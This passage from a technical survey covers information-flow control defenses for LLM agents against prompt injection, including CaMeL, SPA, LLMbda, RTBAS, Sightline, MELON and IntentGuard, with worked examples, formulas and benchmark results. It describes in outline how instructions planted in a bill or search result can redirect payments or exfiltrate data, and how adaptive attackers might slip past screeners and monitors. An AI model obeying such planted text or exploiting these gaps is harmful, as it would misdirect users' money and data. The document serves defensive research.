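CaMeL normally checks a policy only when the program reaches a tool call, by which time the agent may have done a lot of work. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a finite-state machine, in which each state is a point in the program and each transition is a possible next step. It also records which tools the program calls and where their arguments come from. A model checker, which is software that examines every possible path through such a machine, then tests the rules. One rule for payments is

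AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)),

where AG means "in every state on every path". The rule forbids a payment if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. In the December bill program, both come from the quarantined model's reading of the file, so CaMeLoT would reject the program before the agent opened the file.

Rules can also cover a whole task, such as requiring an agent to resolve or escalate an incident ticket before finishing. CaMeL cannot easily express such a rule as a check on a single call. Rules that depend on values, such as whether a payee is a verified contact, can still be checked only when the program runs. CaMeLoT assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, so it can reject some safe programs.

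When a program breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes the offending path to the planner and prompts it to repair the program. This works well if the program left out a step, such as getting approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. The program that pays the bill is harder to repair because the user's request contains neither the account number nor the amount. If the planner made up both values, the new program would satisfy the payment rule, because CaMeLoT treats constants in the program as trusted.

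## Implicit flows: influence that passes through decisions

CaMeLoT treats constants in a program as trusted because the planner wrote them before any tool returned data. But data that arrives later can still determine which constant the program uses. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, illustrate this with two statements:

```
y := 1
if x = 0 then y := 0
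```

Suppose x is a secret that is either 0 or 1, and a program sets y to 1 if x is 1 and to 0 otherwise. The program never copies x and assigns only constants to y, but y always ends up equal to x, so anyone who can read y learns the secret. If x is untrusted instead of secret, the same program lets an outsider choose y.

Denning and Denning call this an implicit flow, because x influences y by determining whether a statement runs. An assignment such as y := x produces an explicit flow. Implicit flows are hard to track while a program runs. When x is 1, the assignment in the second statement never happens, so software that follows only executed assignments leaves y's label unchanged, even though y reveals x just as fully as when x is 0.

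Denning and Denning's solution was to check the program before it runs. For an "if" statement, the checker joins the labels of everything in the condition, and information with the joined label must be allowed to flow into every variable that either branch could change. The same rule applies to "while" loops. This rejects some safe programs, such as one that assigns a secret to y only if x is both equal and unequal to 0. Denning and Denning show that no checker can avoid all such errors, because deciding exactly which programs leak would require solving the halting problem.

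### Noninterference and explicit secrecy

The property that rules out both kinds of flow is noninterference. Suppose a program runs twice, on data that differ only in their secret parts. Someone who can see only public data must not be able to tell the results apart. If d₁ =_L d₂ means that two states of the data agree on everything public, and P(d) is the state after program P has run on d, then noninterference requires that

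d₁ =_L d₂ implies P(d₁) =_L P(d₂).

For integrity, the two runs differ only in untrusted data, and the trusted results must match. The two-statement program fails either way.

FIDES offers a weaker guarantee. Costa and colleagues show that taint tracking, which passes labels along with data during a run, can enforce a confidentiality property called explicit secrecy. Let g be the function that summarizes what the tool calls in one particular run do to the data. Explicit secrecy requires that

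d₁ =_L d₂ implies g(d₁) =_L g(d₂).

The definition applies the same g to both states, so it does not account for why the run took those steps. The two-statement program therefore passes. When x is 0, g sets y to 0, and when x is 1, g sets y to 1. Neither function reads x, but x alone determines which one describes the run.

Someone who can see an agent's tool calls may thus learn something from the choice and order of those calls. The definition also excludes timing and the size of network packets. Costa and colleagues accepted these gaps because they considered noninterference too restrictive for agents. Noninterference would essentially forbid an agent from using any tool that may write to a public place after using one that may read a secret. An agent that had checked a private calendar could no longer post in a public forum, whatever the post contained.

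The gap is smaller for integrity, because the trusted-action policy also checks the label on the decision to make a call.

### What untrusted data can decide

Untrusted data can determine which tools an agent calls, how often and in what order it calls them, and whether it stops early. Fixing the plan in advance limits this influence but does not remove it. Peters-Gill and colleagues define control-flow integrity so that untrusted data may select among the branches already in a CaMeL program but may not add new ones.

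The protection therefore depends on which branches the planner writes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe an extreme case from AgentDojo's banking suite, where the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planner wrote a program that could respond to the file's instructions by calling any of the available tools. The program never changed, but the file's contents could determine which tools it called, and two attacks succeeded in runs without policy checks.

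Attackers can sometimes influence the planner in a similar way even when their text is hidden from it. In the FIDES example about the Slack channel with the fewest messages, the planner sees each channel's message count but not the text of the messages. An outsider who can post in a channel can change its count, and so can change which channel Alice joins.

### The program-counter label

To track such influence, a system can keep a program-counter label, usually written pc. This records the labels of the conditions that led to the current step. (In a processor, the program counter holds the current position in the program.) *SPA* uses one to check an agent's plan before any tool runs. The planner writes the complete plan in a small language that includes branches and loops, and a checker gives each step the label

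pc ⊔ (the labels of all the step's inputs).

At the start, pc is the label of the user's request. When the checker reaches a branch with condition p, or a loop over a list v, it examines the steps inside under

pc′ = pc ⊔ label(p) or pc′ = pc ⊔ label(v).

After the branch or loop, the checker returns to the earlier pc.

In a variant of the December bill task, the user types out the account number and the amount, and asks the agent to pay only if the bill is marked unpaid. The agent must also send the user a fixed message at the end. The table traces the integrity labels through this task, assuming that payments require a trusted label.

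| Step | pc | Inputs | Combined label | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the bill | T | T | T | Passes, and the contents get the label U |
| Ask the quarantined model whether the bill is unpaid | T | U | U | Passes, and the answer gets the label U |
| If it is unpaid, pay the amount and account the user typed | U | T | U | Fails |
| Send the fixed message | T | T | T | Passes |

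Both of the payment's arguments are trusted, but it fails because the bill determines whether it happens. SPA then rejects the whole plan, so the agent never opens the file. The CaMeLoT rule for payments would accept this plan because it checks only where the recipient and the amount came from.

Loops work the same way. Suppose the user asks the agent to send an accountant the same reminder once for each bill in a shared folder. If outsiders can add files to the folder, the list of bills is untrusted, and so is everything inside the loop. The text and the address come from the user, but outsiders can influence how many reminders the accountant receives. If the list were secret, the number of reminders would reveal its length, and the rule for confidentiality labels would cover that too.

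SPA also prevents variables created inside a branch from being used outside it, so its planner cannot write Denning and Denning's program. One implicit flow remains because SPA ends the whole task if a step fails. A failure inside a branch can therefore determine whether the steps after the branch run, but those steps do not carry the label of the branch's condition.

### CaMeL's normal and strict modes

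As a program runs, CaMeL's normal mode records only the values used to compute each new value. Strict mode also records the conditions under which that computation ran. In the conditional payment, normal mode would treat the account number and the amount as coming only from the user. Strict mode would add the bill as a source, so a policy that requires trusted sources would refuse the payment or ask the user to confirm it.

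Tracking conditions at run time still has the weakness that Denning and Denning's program exposes. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL blocks an email when a secret condition directly controls whether the program sends it. But if the condition controls an assignment, CaMeL changes the variable's label only when the assignment runs. If the program skips the assignment, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals which branch the program took.

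The other gap they found is outside the interpreter, in the loop that gets a new program from the planner when one fails. This loop does not track labels. Whether a policy blocks a program can depend on a secret, so each failure may reveal a little about it, and repeated attempts can reveal more. CaMeL's developers recognized this problem and censored the error messages sent to the planner, but this provides no formal guarantee.

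Garby and colleagues designed a programming language for agents, LLMbda, to close these gaps. They proved a form of noninterference for every program in it, including programs that a model generates while the agent runs, and checked the proof by computer. Because language models are random, the theorem compares probabilities instead of single results. It also allows a secret to affect whether a program finishes. If μ and ν are the distributions of what an observer sees in two runs that differ only in secrets, and div is the probability that a run never finishes, then

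distance(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2.

If each run has a 2% chance of not finishing, no observable outcome can differ in probability by more than 2 percentage points. This bound applies to a single execution, so an untracked retry loop can exceed it. The paper's own agent, RANDORI, tests and repairs its program on artificial data until it works, so the real data cannot influence the repairs.

### Side channels

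A side channel reveals information through something other than the data a program is meant to send, such as how long the program takes to run. *PolicySniff* (2026), a paper about leaks through shared graphics processors, summarizes the cases that CaMeL's developers analyzed: a secret may determine whether the program makes an outside request, an error may change which visible actions follow, and a program with access to a clock may learn something from timing. Strict mode addresses the first two, and CaMeL's interpreter doesn't provide the clock needed for the third.

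Tallam and Miller discuss a related leak in which the number of times a loop runs depends on a secret. They suggest capping repetitions or combining repeated requests into one. These measures reduce what an observer can learn from the agent's requests, but they do not cover every physical trace of a computation. Costa and colleagues leave timing out of their model, and SPA excludes side channels in the hardware and software it trusts.

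### Decisions inside a language model

The checkers in SPA and CaMeL can find a condition because it is written in the program. When a model decides to call a tool after reading an email, no such condition is written down. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes part of the difficulty to the model processing its context as one stream of tokens, which may combine information from several sources. Any token might affect what a summary includes or omits.

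A yes-or-no answer from a quarantined model resembles Denning and Denning's program because the model chooses between two constants. An instruction hidden in the text can change that choice without appearing in the answer. FIDES, CaMeL and SPA therefore give the answer the labels of everything the quarantined model read. This covers such influence without locating it, but adds to label creep.

The conversation with a model can also act as a variable. In an example from Garby and colleagues, a program tells a model to remember that x is false. If a secret is true, the program then tells the model to set x to true. Finally, it asks the model for x. LLMbda stops the program when it tries to send the second message, because a secret condition may not change a conversation labeled public. If the secret is false, the program skips that message and finishes. The secret can still affect whether the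 program finishes, which the theorem allows.

### Auditing influence after a run

Another approach is to estimate what influenced each action after the run has ended. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which does this by analyzing the run's log. Someone first lists the tools that may return an attacker's text (sources) and the tools whose use could cause harm (sinks). NeuroTaint then builds a graph that connects sources to later actions, including actions in later sessions that reuse saved data.

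For each call to a sink, NeuroTaint first looks for explicit influence. It adds a unique marker to source text and checks whether the marker reappears. It also looks for shared wording and for similar meaning, comparing both whole documents and smaller passages. If it finds nothing, it tests for implicit influence. It replaces the source's result with a neutral one, such as "No relevant information found", and uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have made the call. If the judgment is no, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the decision.

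In one test case, an agent normally passes search results to a tool that runs code. A planted result claims that a compliance rule requires sending all results to an outside address first, and the agent does so. The call contains the agent's research, not the planted text, so a search for copied content would find no connection between the call and the planted result.

The counterfactual test relies on a model's prediction of what the agent would have done, and the confidence score is the model's own estimate. NeuroTaint also replaces sources one at a time. If either of two planted pages could have caused the call on its own, replacing just one would change nothing, and the test could miss both.

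Cai and colleagues built a benchmark, TaintBench, with 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, source content is supposed to influence a sink. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1-mini as the agent and took the majority result.

| Measure | NeuroTaint | FIDES, adapted as a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of influence found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
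| F1 score (combines precision and recall) | 0.928 | 0.522 |
| Implicit cases found, out of 40 | 37 | 17 |

The comparison probably understates what FIDES can detect. The context label that Costa and colleagues describe would mark any call the planner chose after reading a poisoned search result, even if the call copied nothing from it. The adapted version raised no alarms on four of the 20 frameworks, which suggests it did not work as intended there. Its many false alarms are more informative, because a context label treats every later action as influenced.

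TaintBench's labels also describe what each scenario was designed to do, not what happened in a particular run. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint's recall fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. Cai and colleagues suggest that stronger models may refuse some attacks before they reach a sink, which would leave no influence to find.

The audit adds little overhead, about 0.25 seconds per unit of execution, and the counterfactual queries use 457 tokens on average. It can help an investigator work out which page misled an agent, but by then the agent has already sent the money or the email.

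### The cost of tracking decisions

On AgentDojo, turning on information-flow control in SPA stopped the four of 949 attacks (0.4%) that its fixed plans had let through, but reduced clean utility from 53.0% to 29.0%. The program-counter label probably accounts for only part of that loss. Most of the rejected plans passed untrusted data directly to a tool that required trusted inputs, and only nine of the 97 tasks contain a condition that controls a later action. SPA's evaluation doesn't separately measure how much utility is lost by tracking conditions. It also used a fixed attack that plants instructions, so it provides little evidence about an attacker who changes a fact that the plan depends on.

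Garby and colleagues' results look more favorable. With GPT-5.2, RANDORI completed 36 of 48 runs of AgentDojo's banking tasks while tracking every condition. CaMeL completed 32 without policy checks and 18 with them. But RANDORI enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and its planner is allowed to mark particular untrusted data as trusted in advance. Without that permission, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. The samples are small, with margins of error of at least about 19 percentage points.

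The value of stricter tracking depends on what a decision can do. Revealing one yes-or-no fact may be harmless, at least if an attacker cannot repeat the process to learn more. For integrity, influence over a single yes-or-no decision can cause great harm, such as when it determines whether an agent deletes a database. But users often want outside data to decide something, as when they ask an agent to pay a bill only if it is unpaid.

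A system can therefore reserve strict tracking for the cases that need it. Tallam and Miller propose turning on strict mode automatically when the length of a loop depends on a secret, then blocking consequential calls or asking the user to confirm them. Confirmation would also suit the conditional payment, because the user already supplied the account number and the amount and would only need to check whether the bill is really unpaid.

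## Label creep and estimating which inputs mattered

Under a context label, one untrusted result affects every later action, even unrelated ones. Tracking each value separately reduces this label creep, and splitting a task among several agents can too. Some researchers estimate which inputs affected an output, so that software can drop the labels of the others.

### Label creep in a ten-call run

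Suppose a user asks an agent to do end-of-month chores. The amount the user types for the savings transfer, the saved payees (including the one for rent), the calendar and the contacts are trusted. Only the December bill may contain an outsider's text. The table shows the integrity label on each call when the agent has one label for its whole context and when each value has its own.

| Call | Uses the bill's contents? | One context label | Separate labels |
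|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the saved payees | No | T | T |
| 2. Read the calendar | No | T | T |
| 3. Read the December bill (the result is untrusted) | No | T | T |
| 4. Pay the rent to a saved payee | No | U | T |
| 5. Pay the December bill | Yes | U | U |
| 6. Look up a housemate's email address | No | U | T |
| 7. Move the typed sum into savings | No | U | T |
| 8. Add the bill's next due date to the calendar | Yes | U | U |
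| 9. Email the housemate a rent reminder | No | U | T |
| 10. Email the housemate their share of the bill | Yes | U | U |

All seven calls after the third inherit U with a single context label, but only three do with separate labels, so the other four U labels are creep. A policy that requires a trusted label for every consequential action would block six calls with the context label and three with separate labels.

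The lower count assumes that the planner never reads the bill and that no decision depends on it. If the user wanted the rent paid only when the bill is below a certain amount, the program-counter label would make call 4 untrusted too. Labels also spread through results, as in *SPA*, so if the agent had taken the housemate's name from the bill, the address in call 6 and the email in call 9 would be untrusted.

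Under a context label, the order of the calls matters too. An agent that made the four unrelated calls before opening the bill would also have only three untrusted calls. But an agent that chooses one call at a time may not know in advance which calls it will need.

### Splitting the work among agents

Another way to contain a label is to have separate agents handle the bill and the rent, each with its own context. In a November simulation study, *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured how much such choices can help. They represented each task as a graph of tool calls, with an arrow wherever one call needs another's output, and generated thousands of these graphs at random without running a language model.

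A second graph represents the agents and the links between them. The simulation assigns each tool call to an agent and marks some calls as sensitive. An agent that makes a sensitive call, or handles data from one, keeps the sensitive label for the rest of the task, and nothing ever removes it. The study measures utility loss as

(calls that introduce the sensitive label or run under it) / (all calls).

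The networks included a ring, a star with a central coordinator, a hierarchy, a mesh that links every pair of agents, and five random networks. Gregory and colleagues compared them with an ideal network for each task, which links two agents exactly when one needs the other's output.

Denser networks, meaning those with a larger share of the possible links between agents, lost less utility. The rank correlation between density and utility loss was −0.96, but it covers only nine networks, so the direction is more informative than the exact figure. When two agents have no direct link, their messages pass through other agents, and each of those agents picks up the label. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, the star lost about 5 percentage points more than the ideal network, the hierarchy about 4 and the ring about 3. The mesh performed as well as the ideal network.

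Adding agents also reduced the loss, but it gives a security team more links to monitor. A mesh of five agents has 10 links, and a mesh of 20 has 190. Concentrating the sensitive calls in a few agents, such as a dedicated banking agent, reduced the loss in every network.

None of these changes eliminated the loss, because even in the ideal network, a call that needs sensitive data has to run under the sensitive label. Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design alone cannot remove the loss and that systems also need safe ways to loosen labels. This result follows partly from their measure, which counts the sensitive calls themselves, so if 10 of 20 calls are sensitive, the loss is at least 50% in any network. The measure also counts labeled calls rather than failed tasks, and a policy might allow many of those calls.

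### Testing whether an answer needs the untrusted input

Software could measure how much each input influenced an output, instead of giving the output the labels of everything the model read. For example, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests removing an input and observing how the model's behavior changes.

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues developed a test of this kind in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (2024). Their system first generates an answer from all the retrieved documents. It then checks how likely the model would be to give the same answer from only the documents with a less restrictive label. If the likelihood barely changes, the system discards the other documents, generates a new answer and gives it the less restrictive label.

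The test uses perplexity, which measures how unexpected a model finds a text. For an answer y with n tokens, a prompt x and a set of documents C,

PPL(y | x, C) = (∏ p(yᵢ | x, C, earlier tokens))^(−1/n).

Let C′ be the documents whose labels are no more restrictive than L′. The system may use L′ if

PPL(y | x, C′) − PPL(y | x, C) ≤ λ,

where λ is a tolerance that someone sets in advance. Suppose the model gives each token of an answer a probability of 50% with all the documents and 40% with only the trusted ones. The perplexities are 2 and 2.5, so the difference is 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.2, the answer would keep its untrusted label.

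In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how many people live in New York City. A trusted search result gives approximately 8.4 million and an untrusted one gives around 8 million. The model can answer from the trusted result alone, so the answer can be trusted even though the search also returned untrusted text.

The test worked well on a set of 40 agent conversations. The label could be improved in 20 of them, and the system improved 17 with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 19 with a 70-billion-parameter one. On a larger set of questions about news articles, it improved only 57% and 39% of the labels that could be improved, even when the search always found the relevant articles. The results also depended heavily on the choice of λ.

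Siddiqui and colleagues also tried asking the model which documents had influenced its answer. In a test with 14 documents per question, the 70-billion-parameter model identified exactly the right combinations 12.7% of the time, compared with 85.9% for the perplexity test.

The system needs just one comparison when there are only two labels, because it can remove all the untrusted documents at once, but the number of comparisons can grow exponentially when there are many unordered labels. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES could use this kind of propagation, but they left it out for simplicity.

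A perfect test of which inputs mattered would still leave the December bill payment untrusted, because the agent needs the bill to find the account number. Estimating influence can remove only the labels added by label creep.

### RTBAS and its screeners

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to tool calls. Before the agent writes its next message, a screener selects the parts of the history that the message should depend on. RTBAS joins their labels and hides everything with a label more restrictive than the joined one. The agent then chooses its tool call based on what remains. If the tool's policy doesn't allow the joined label, RTBAS asks the user to confirm the call.

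In the ten-call run, a good screener would select only the request and the saved payees for the rent payment. Their joined label is T, so RTBAS would hide the bill and the agent could pay the rent. For the next call, the screener would select the bill, the label would become U, and the user would have to confirm the payment. RTBAS could then hide the bill again for the transfer to savings and the label would return to T, which a context label never does.

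Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One prompts a language model to identify the relevant parts of the history, which RTBAS has marked with numbered tags. The other uses attention, the mechanism by which a model moves information from one token to another. The agent writes a preliminary message, and a small open model processes it together with the history. A neural network then uses the small model's attention scores to estimate which parts mattered. RTBAS hides the rest before the agent writes its final message.

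With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, both screeners stopped every attack that violated the security policy. RTBAS missed one injection, which was in text that the labels treated as the user's own. Without an attack, utility fell by 10% with the language model screener and 7.4% with the attention screener. In the Slack suite, the agent completed only 22% of tasks with the language model screener and 33% with the attention screener, mostly because the tasks required it to act on web pages. RTBAS skipped disallowed calls in these tests instead of asking for confirmation, so some of the tasks could have succeeded if a user had been able to approve the calls.

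Both screeners roughly doubled the cost and running time of the banking tasks. Zhong and colleagues trained the attention screener on 40 AgentDojo test cases, so it may perform worse elsewhere than it did on that benchmark.

A separate test of the screeners used 37 tasks involving private data, where the goal was to ask for confirmation only when a call would reveal that data. Asking before every call led to unnecessary requests in 29.7% of cases. The language model screener reduced this to 8.1% and the attention screener to 16.2%.

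### What happens when a test misses an influence

Suppose the screener wrongly decides that paying the December bill does not depend on the bill. RTBAS gives the call a trusted label but hides the bill before the agent writes the call, so an instruction in the bill cannot reach the agent at that step, even if the attacker wrote it to fool the screener. Without the bill, the agent may be unable to complete the task.

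Siddiqui and colleagues' system has the same protection because it discards the original answer, which may have depended on a document the test missed, and returns only the new one.

This protection does not guarantee that the new output is correct. An agent that cannot see the account number might invent one, as DRIFT's planner invented Lily's email address, and the invented number would have a trusted label. An attacker can also make the system less useful. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that distracting content can prevent the system from improving a label at all.

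A missed influence is more serious if the system keeps the original output and only removes the label, because later checks then trust an output that the attacker's text may have determined. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) similarly points out that if a monitor blocks 99% of unauthorized actions, attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

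Keeping the original output avoids a second run of the model and lets an investigator analyze calls that have already happened.

### Sightline and calibrated misses

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, try to quantify the misses. Given a prompt and the output a model produced from it, Sightline estimates which inputs the output used. It processes both texts once and records how much each part of the model attends to each input while producing the output.

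Attention alone does not show which inputs mattered. Xu and colleagues prove that a small change to an input in a standard transformer can affect the output only through attention. But the model can attend strongly to an input without using it, and it can attend very weakly to an input that determines the output, because a different value would have attracted more attention. In their constructed example, an input receives about two billionths of the attention, yet changing it reverses the output.

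Sightline therefore uses a classifier, trained on labeled examples, to turn the attention measurements into a score for each input. It then chooses a threshold that limits how often it misses a real influence. The calibration takes one known influence from each of n groups of labeled calls and ranks their scores from lowest to highest. For a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

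k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋.

Sightline drops the label of any input that scores below the threshold. With 999 groups and a permitted miss rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. The chance that a new influence scores below it is at most 10/(999 + 1), or 1%, provided the new case comes from the same distribution as the calibration cases.

Xu and colleagues tested Sightline on an agent running Qwen3-8B, using recorded AgentDojo runs that contained attacks. Their main comparison covered 120 tool-call steps from 106 runs. With a permitted miss rate of 5%, Sightline removed 50.0% of the label creep, which consists of labels from inputs the call did not use. Its actual miss rate, the share of real influences missed in each run, averaged across runs, was 3.9%. The next best method removed 38.3% of the label creep, and six others, including RTBAS's attention screener, removed at most 15.7%.

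They also applied a policy that blocks any consequential action with an untrusted label. It blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack. This is encouraging, but with so few calls, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 8%. The attacks came from recorded runs, so no attacker had adapted to Sightline.

An adaptive attacker could also undermine the statistical guarantee. The 3.9% miss rate is an average over cases like those already seen in calibration. An attacker can look for unusual text that receives a low score but still changes the agent's action, and the average does not limit how often such text would succeed.

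Sightline's advantage over other methods comes partly from two situations that make influence hard to measure:

- **Duplicated content.** Like NeuroTaint, a test that removes one input at a time can miss an influence if two documents contain the same account number.
- **Confident answers.** *GIF* (2026) proposes replacing all-or-nothing labels with a measure of how much small changes to an input would shift the model's output. Xu and colleagues prove that this measure approaches zero when the model is nearly certain of its answer, even if the input determined that answer.

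Sightline is also fairly fast, taking 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call in the main tests. It needs access to a model's internal attention, which is usually unavailable for commercial models. However, an open model can analyze a closed model's recorded prompt and output about as accurately as a model can analyze its own.

Estimating which inputs mattered can remove more labels when more of the prompt is irrelevant. Xu and colleagues found that in ordinary programs that use language models, only 12% to 14% of inputs did not affect the output. For a single call in such a program, even a perfect method could remove only about one label in eight. The share may be larger for an agent that keeps a long history.

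### Rerunning the agent to test an action

Influence tests can also directly determine whether to block an action. NeuroTaint uses a model to predict what the agent would have done without a given source. *MELON* (2025) reruns the agent during the task. The rerun replaces the user's request with a neutral prompt that normally requires no tools, and gives the model all the tool outputs so far as one block of text.

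If the agent still makes a tool call when the user's request is masked, something in the tool outputs probably caused it. MELON saves the calls from these masked runs and compares each call in the original run with all of them, so it can find a match even if the two runs make the call at different steps. It reports an attack if the similarity between an original call and any saved call exceeds a set threshold.

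AttriGuard weakens the outside content instead of changing the request, then reruns the agent to check whether it still makes the same tool call. If it does, the user's request probably explains the call; otherwise, the outside content probably caused it.

The table shows what each rerun should find in three cases, assuming it works as intended.

| Proposed call | With the request masked | With the outside content weakened |
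|---|---|---|
| Move the sum the user typed into savings | Disappears | Persists |
| Make a second payment that a line in the bill demands | Persists | Disappears |
| Complete an item on a to-do list, as the user asked | Persists | Disappears |

The first call passes both tests, and the other two fail both. The second payment is an attack, but the to-do item is what the user wanted. The user's request left the choice of action to the list, so the list caused the call in both a legitimate run and an attack. Rerunning the agent can show that the list caused the call, but not whether the user authorized it.

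The same problem can arise when the user has not explicitly asked the agent to follow anything. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to summarize a GitLab issue, finds that the issue depends on another, and summarizes both. The issue's content prompted the extra step, but it helps the user. They argue that the difference between a useful adjustment and an injection depends on where the text that prompted the change came from and how much the task changes.

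Paying the December bill falls in between. The bill is a demand for payment, so MELON's masked run might pay it, and MELON would then block the payment the user requested. A version of AttriGuard's test that removed the account number would also make the genuine payment impossible. If the weakened bill kept the number, the genuine payment could persist, but so could a payment to an account number an attacker had swapped in.

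MELON has the opposite problem with false claims. In the software package example, poolwarden's description contains no instruction, so the agent would have no reason to install anything when the user's request is masked. MELON would therefore probably allow the installation in the original run.

### Asking which instructions the model means to follow

*Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) presents IntentGuard, a defense that looks for the instruction behind an action without rerunning the agent at every step. IntentGuard inserts text at the start of a reasoning model's reasoning to make it list the instructions it intends to follow, then asks for a revised list when the model is about to finish. It also includes a worked example in which a malicious instruction appears only in the revised list, because many adaptive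 attacks try to change the model's intent partway through.

Software then compares each listed instruction with short passages of the input. If enough of an instruction's words match a passage from an untrusted source, IntentGuard either asks the user to confirm the instruction or hides the passage and runs the model again.

IntentGuard can therefore ignore an instruction that the model does not plan to follow, such as homework instructions in a professor's email that the user wants summarized. It may also catch attacks that do not change a tool call, such as an instruction to add a phishing link to a summary.

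Kang and colleagues tested the passage-hiding version with Qwen3-32B on AgentDojo and on Mind2Web, a benchmark of website tasks. In the strongest attack, PAIR, a language model repeatedly revised each injection, taking the agent's reasoning into account.

| Benchmark | Clean utility, no defense | Clean utility, IntentGuard | ASR under PAIR, no defense | ASR under PAIR, IntentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
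| AgentDojo | 77.3% | 77.3% | 72.3% | 9.2% |
| Mind2Web | 84.0% | 81.0% | 100.0% | 8.5% |

These are large reductions against an attack that adapts to the defense, but the method relies on the model listing its intentions accurately. Kang and colleagues compared the AgentDojo lists with what the agent did under the PAIR attack and found that the agent carried out 10.9% of the instructions even though they were missing from the lists. IntentGuard cannot hide a passage if the model never lists the instruction it contains. A miss therefore threatens security directly, whereas in RTBAS it mainly reduces utility.

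IntentGuard raised no false alarms in either benchmark when there was no attack. This is surprising for AgentDojo, because some of its tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file or on a web page. Complete lists should have included those instructions, and IntentGuard should have flagged them. So the model may have left some legitimate instructions out too.

Kang and colleagues treat any instruction from an untrusted source as malicious, but acknowledge that users sometimes want an agent to follow one. They argue that the only secure way to support this is for the user to mark the relevant content as trusted. If the user marks a whole to-do list as trusted, though, the agent will also trust any item an attacker has added.

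## Declassification and endorsement: who may relax a label

A user who marks a to-do list as trusted is making an exception to a correct label. The list comes from outside and determines what the agent will do, so even perfect tracking would label the resulting actions untrusted. An agent that follows label rules can complete such a task only if someone or something is allowed to make an exception. Paying the December bill also requires an exception, because the account number comes from a file an outsider may have written. So does the reply to Marco, if Alex decides that Marco may see the sales figures after all.

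*Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) calls such exceptions downgrading and distinguishes two kinds. Declassification loosens a confidentiality label so that data may reach more readers. Declassifying the sales figures would let Marco read them. Endorsement raises data from untrusted to trusted. Endorsing the December bill would let its account number determine a payment. Neither operation changes the label that the other controls. LLMbda, the agent language that Garby and colleagues designed, keeps the two separate, so a program that endorses a secret password gets back a value that is still secret.

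Ordinary software needs exceptions too. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, give the example of a program that reports the average salary from a secret database. Even a password checker that rejects a guess reveals that the password is something else.

### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands sort the rules for releasing information by what a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. They suggest the same questions apply to endorsement. The table applies them to the two running examples.

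| Question | Declassifying the sales figures | Endorsing the December bill |
|---|---|---|
| What? | The quarterly total, but not the figures for each customer | The amount and the account number, but no other text |
| Who? | Alex or Priya, but not Marco | The user, but not whoever sent the bill |
| Where? | Only in the step that sends the reply | Only in the step that makes the payment |
| When? | After the company has announced its results | After software has verified a digital signature on the bill |

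A rule that covers only one of the questions can leave a gap. Suppose a shop may log at most four digits of a customer's card number with each purchase. This policy limits what the shop releases but not who chooses the digits, so an attacker could ask for different digits each time and collect the whole number.

*Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime system for agents, closes this kind of gap with a one-shot release. Each release covers one exact payload from one sender to one destination and depends on the versions of the source data and the policy in force. An approval to send Marco the quarterly total would not cover a second message or a revised figure. The system cannot control what Marco does with the total once he has it.

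### Robust declassification

The question of who controls a release matters most for agents, because an attacker who cannot read a secret may still be able to make the agent send it. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, study a property that rules this out. Declassification is robust if an attacker cannot affect what information the system releases or whether it releases any. They illustrate it with a short program, in which z is secret and anyone can read y:

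```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

An attacker might change x to control whether the program releases z, or copy a different secret into z to control what it releases. The declassification is robust only if the attacker can do neither.

Put another way, an attacker who interferes with the system should learn no more than one who merely watches it. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, give a one-line program that fails this test:

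p := u × s

The attacker can read p and set u, but s is secret. If u starts at 0, an attacker who only watches sees p = 0 and learns nothing about s, but one who sets u to 1 can read s directly.

Robustness makes a security review easier, because the reviewer can ignore possible attacks and check only whether the system releases the right information when nobody interferes. The reviewer still has to decide what information is right to release. Myers and colleagues say that robustness alone does not establish that a release is secure. They also find it too strict for many real systems, where some untrusted input has to affect what the system releases, so they add an endorsement operation for that input.

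Sabelfeld and Sands suggest a matching property, robust endorsement, under which untrusted data may not influence the decision to endorse. LLMbda has a rule to this effect, which keeps a value untrusted if an untrusted condition determines whether the program reaches the endorsement. An email therefore cannot cause its own endorsement.

*Nonmalleable Information Flow* adds a requirement called transparent endorsement. A program may endorse a value only if the party who supplied it could have read the information in it. Kanniwadi and Myers explain why with a sealed-bid auction. Bob cannot read Alice's bid, but if he can set his own bid to "Alice's bid plus 1" and the auctioneer's program endorses the result, he wins at the lowest possible price. An agent could make the same mistake with a contractor's email that offers to do a job for $1 less than the lowest other quote in the inbox. If the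 agent works out the figure and the user endorses it, the contractor has used quotes they could not see.

### The Teams policy as robust declassification

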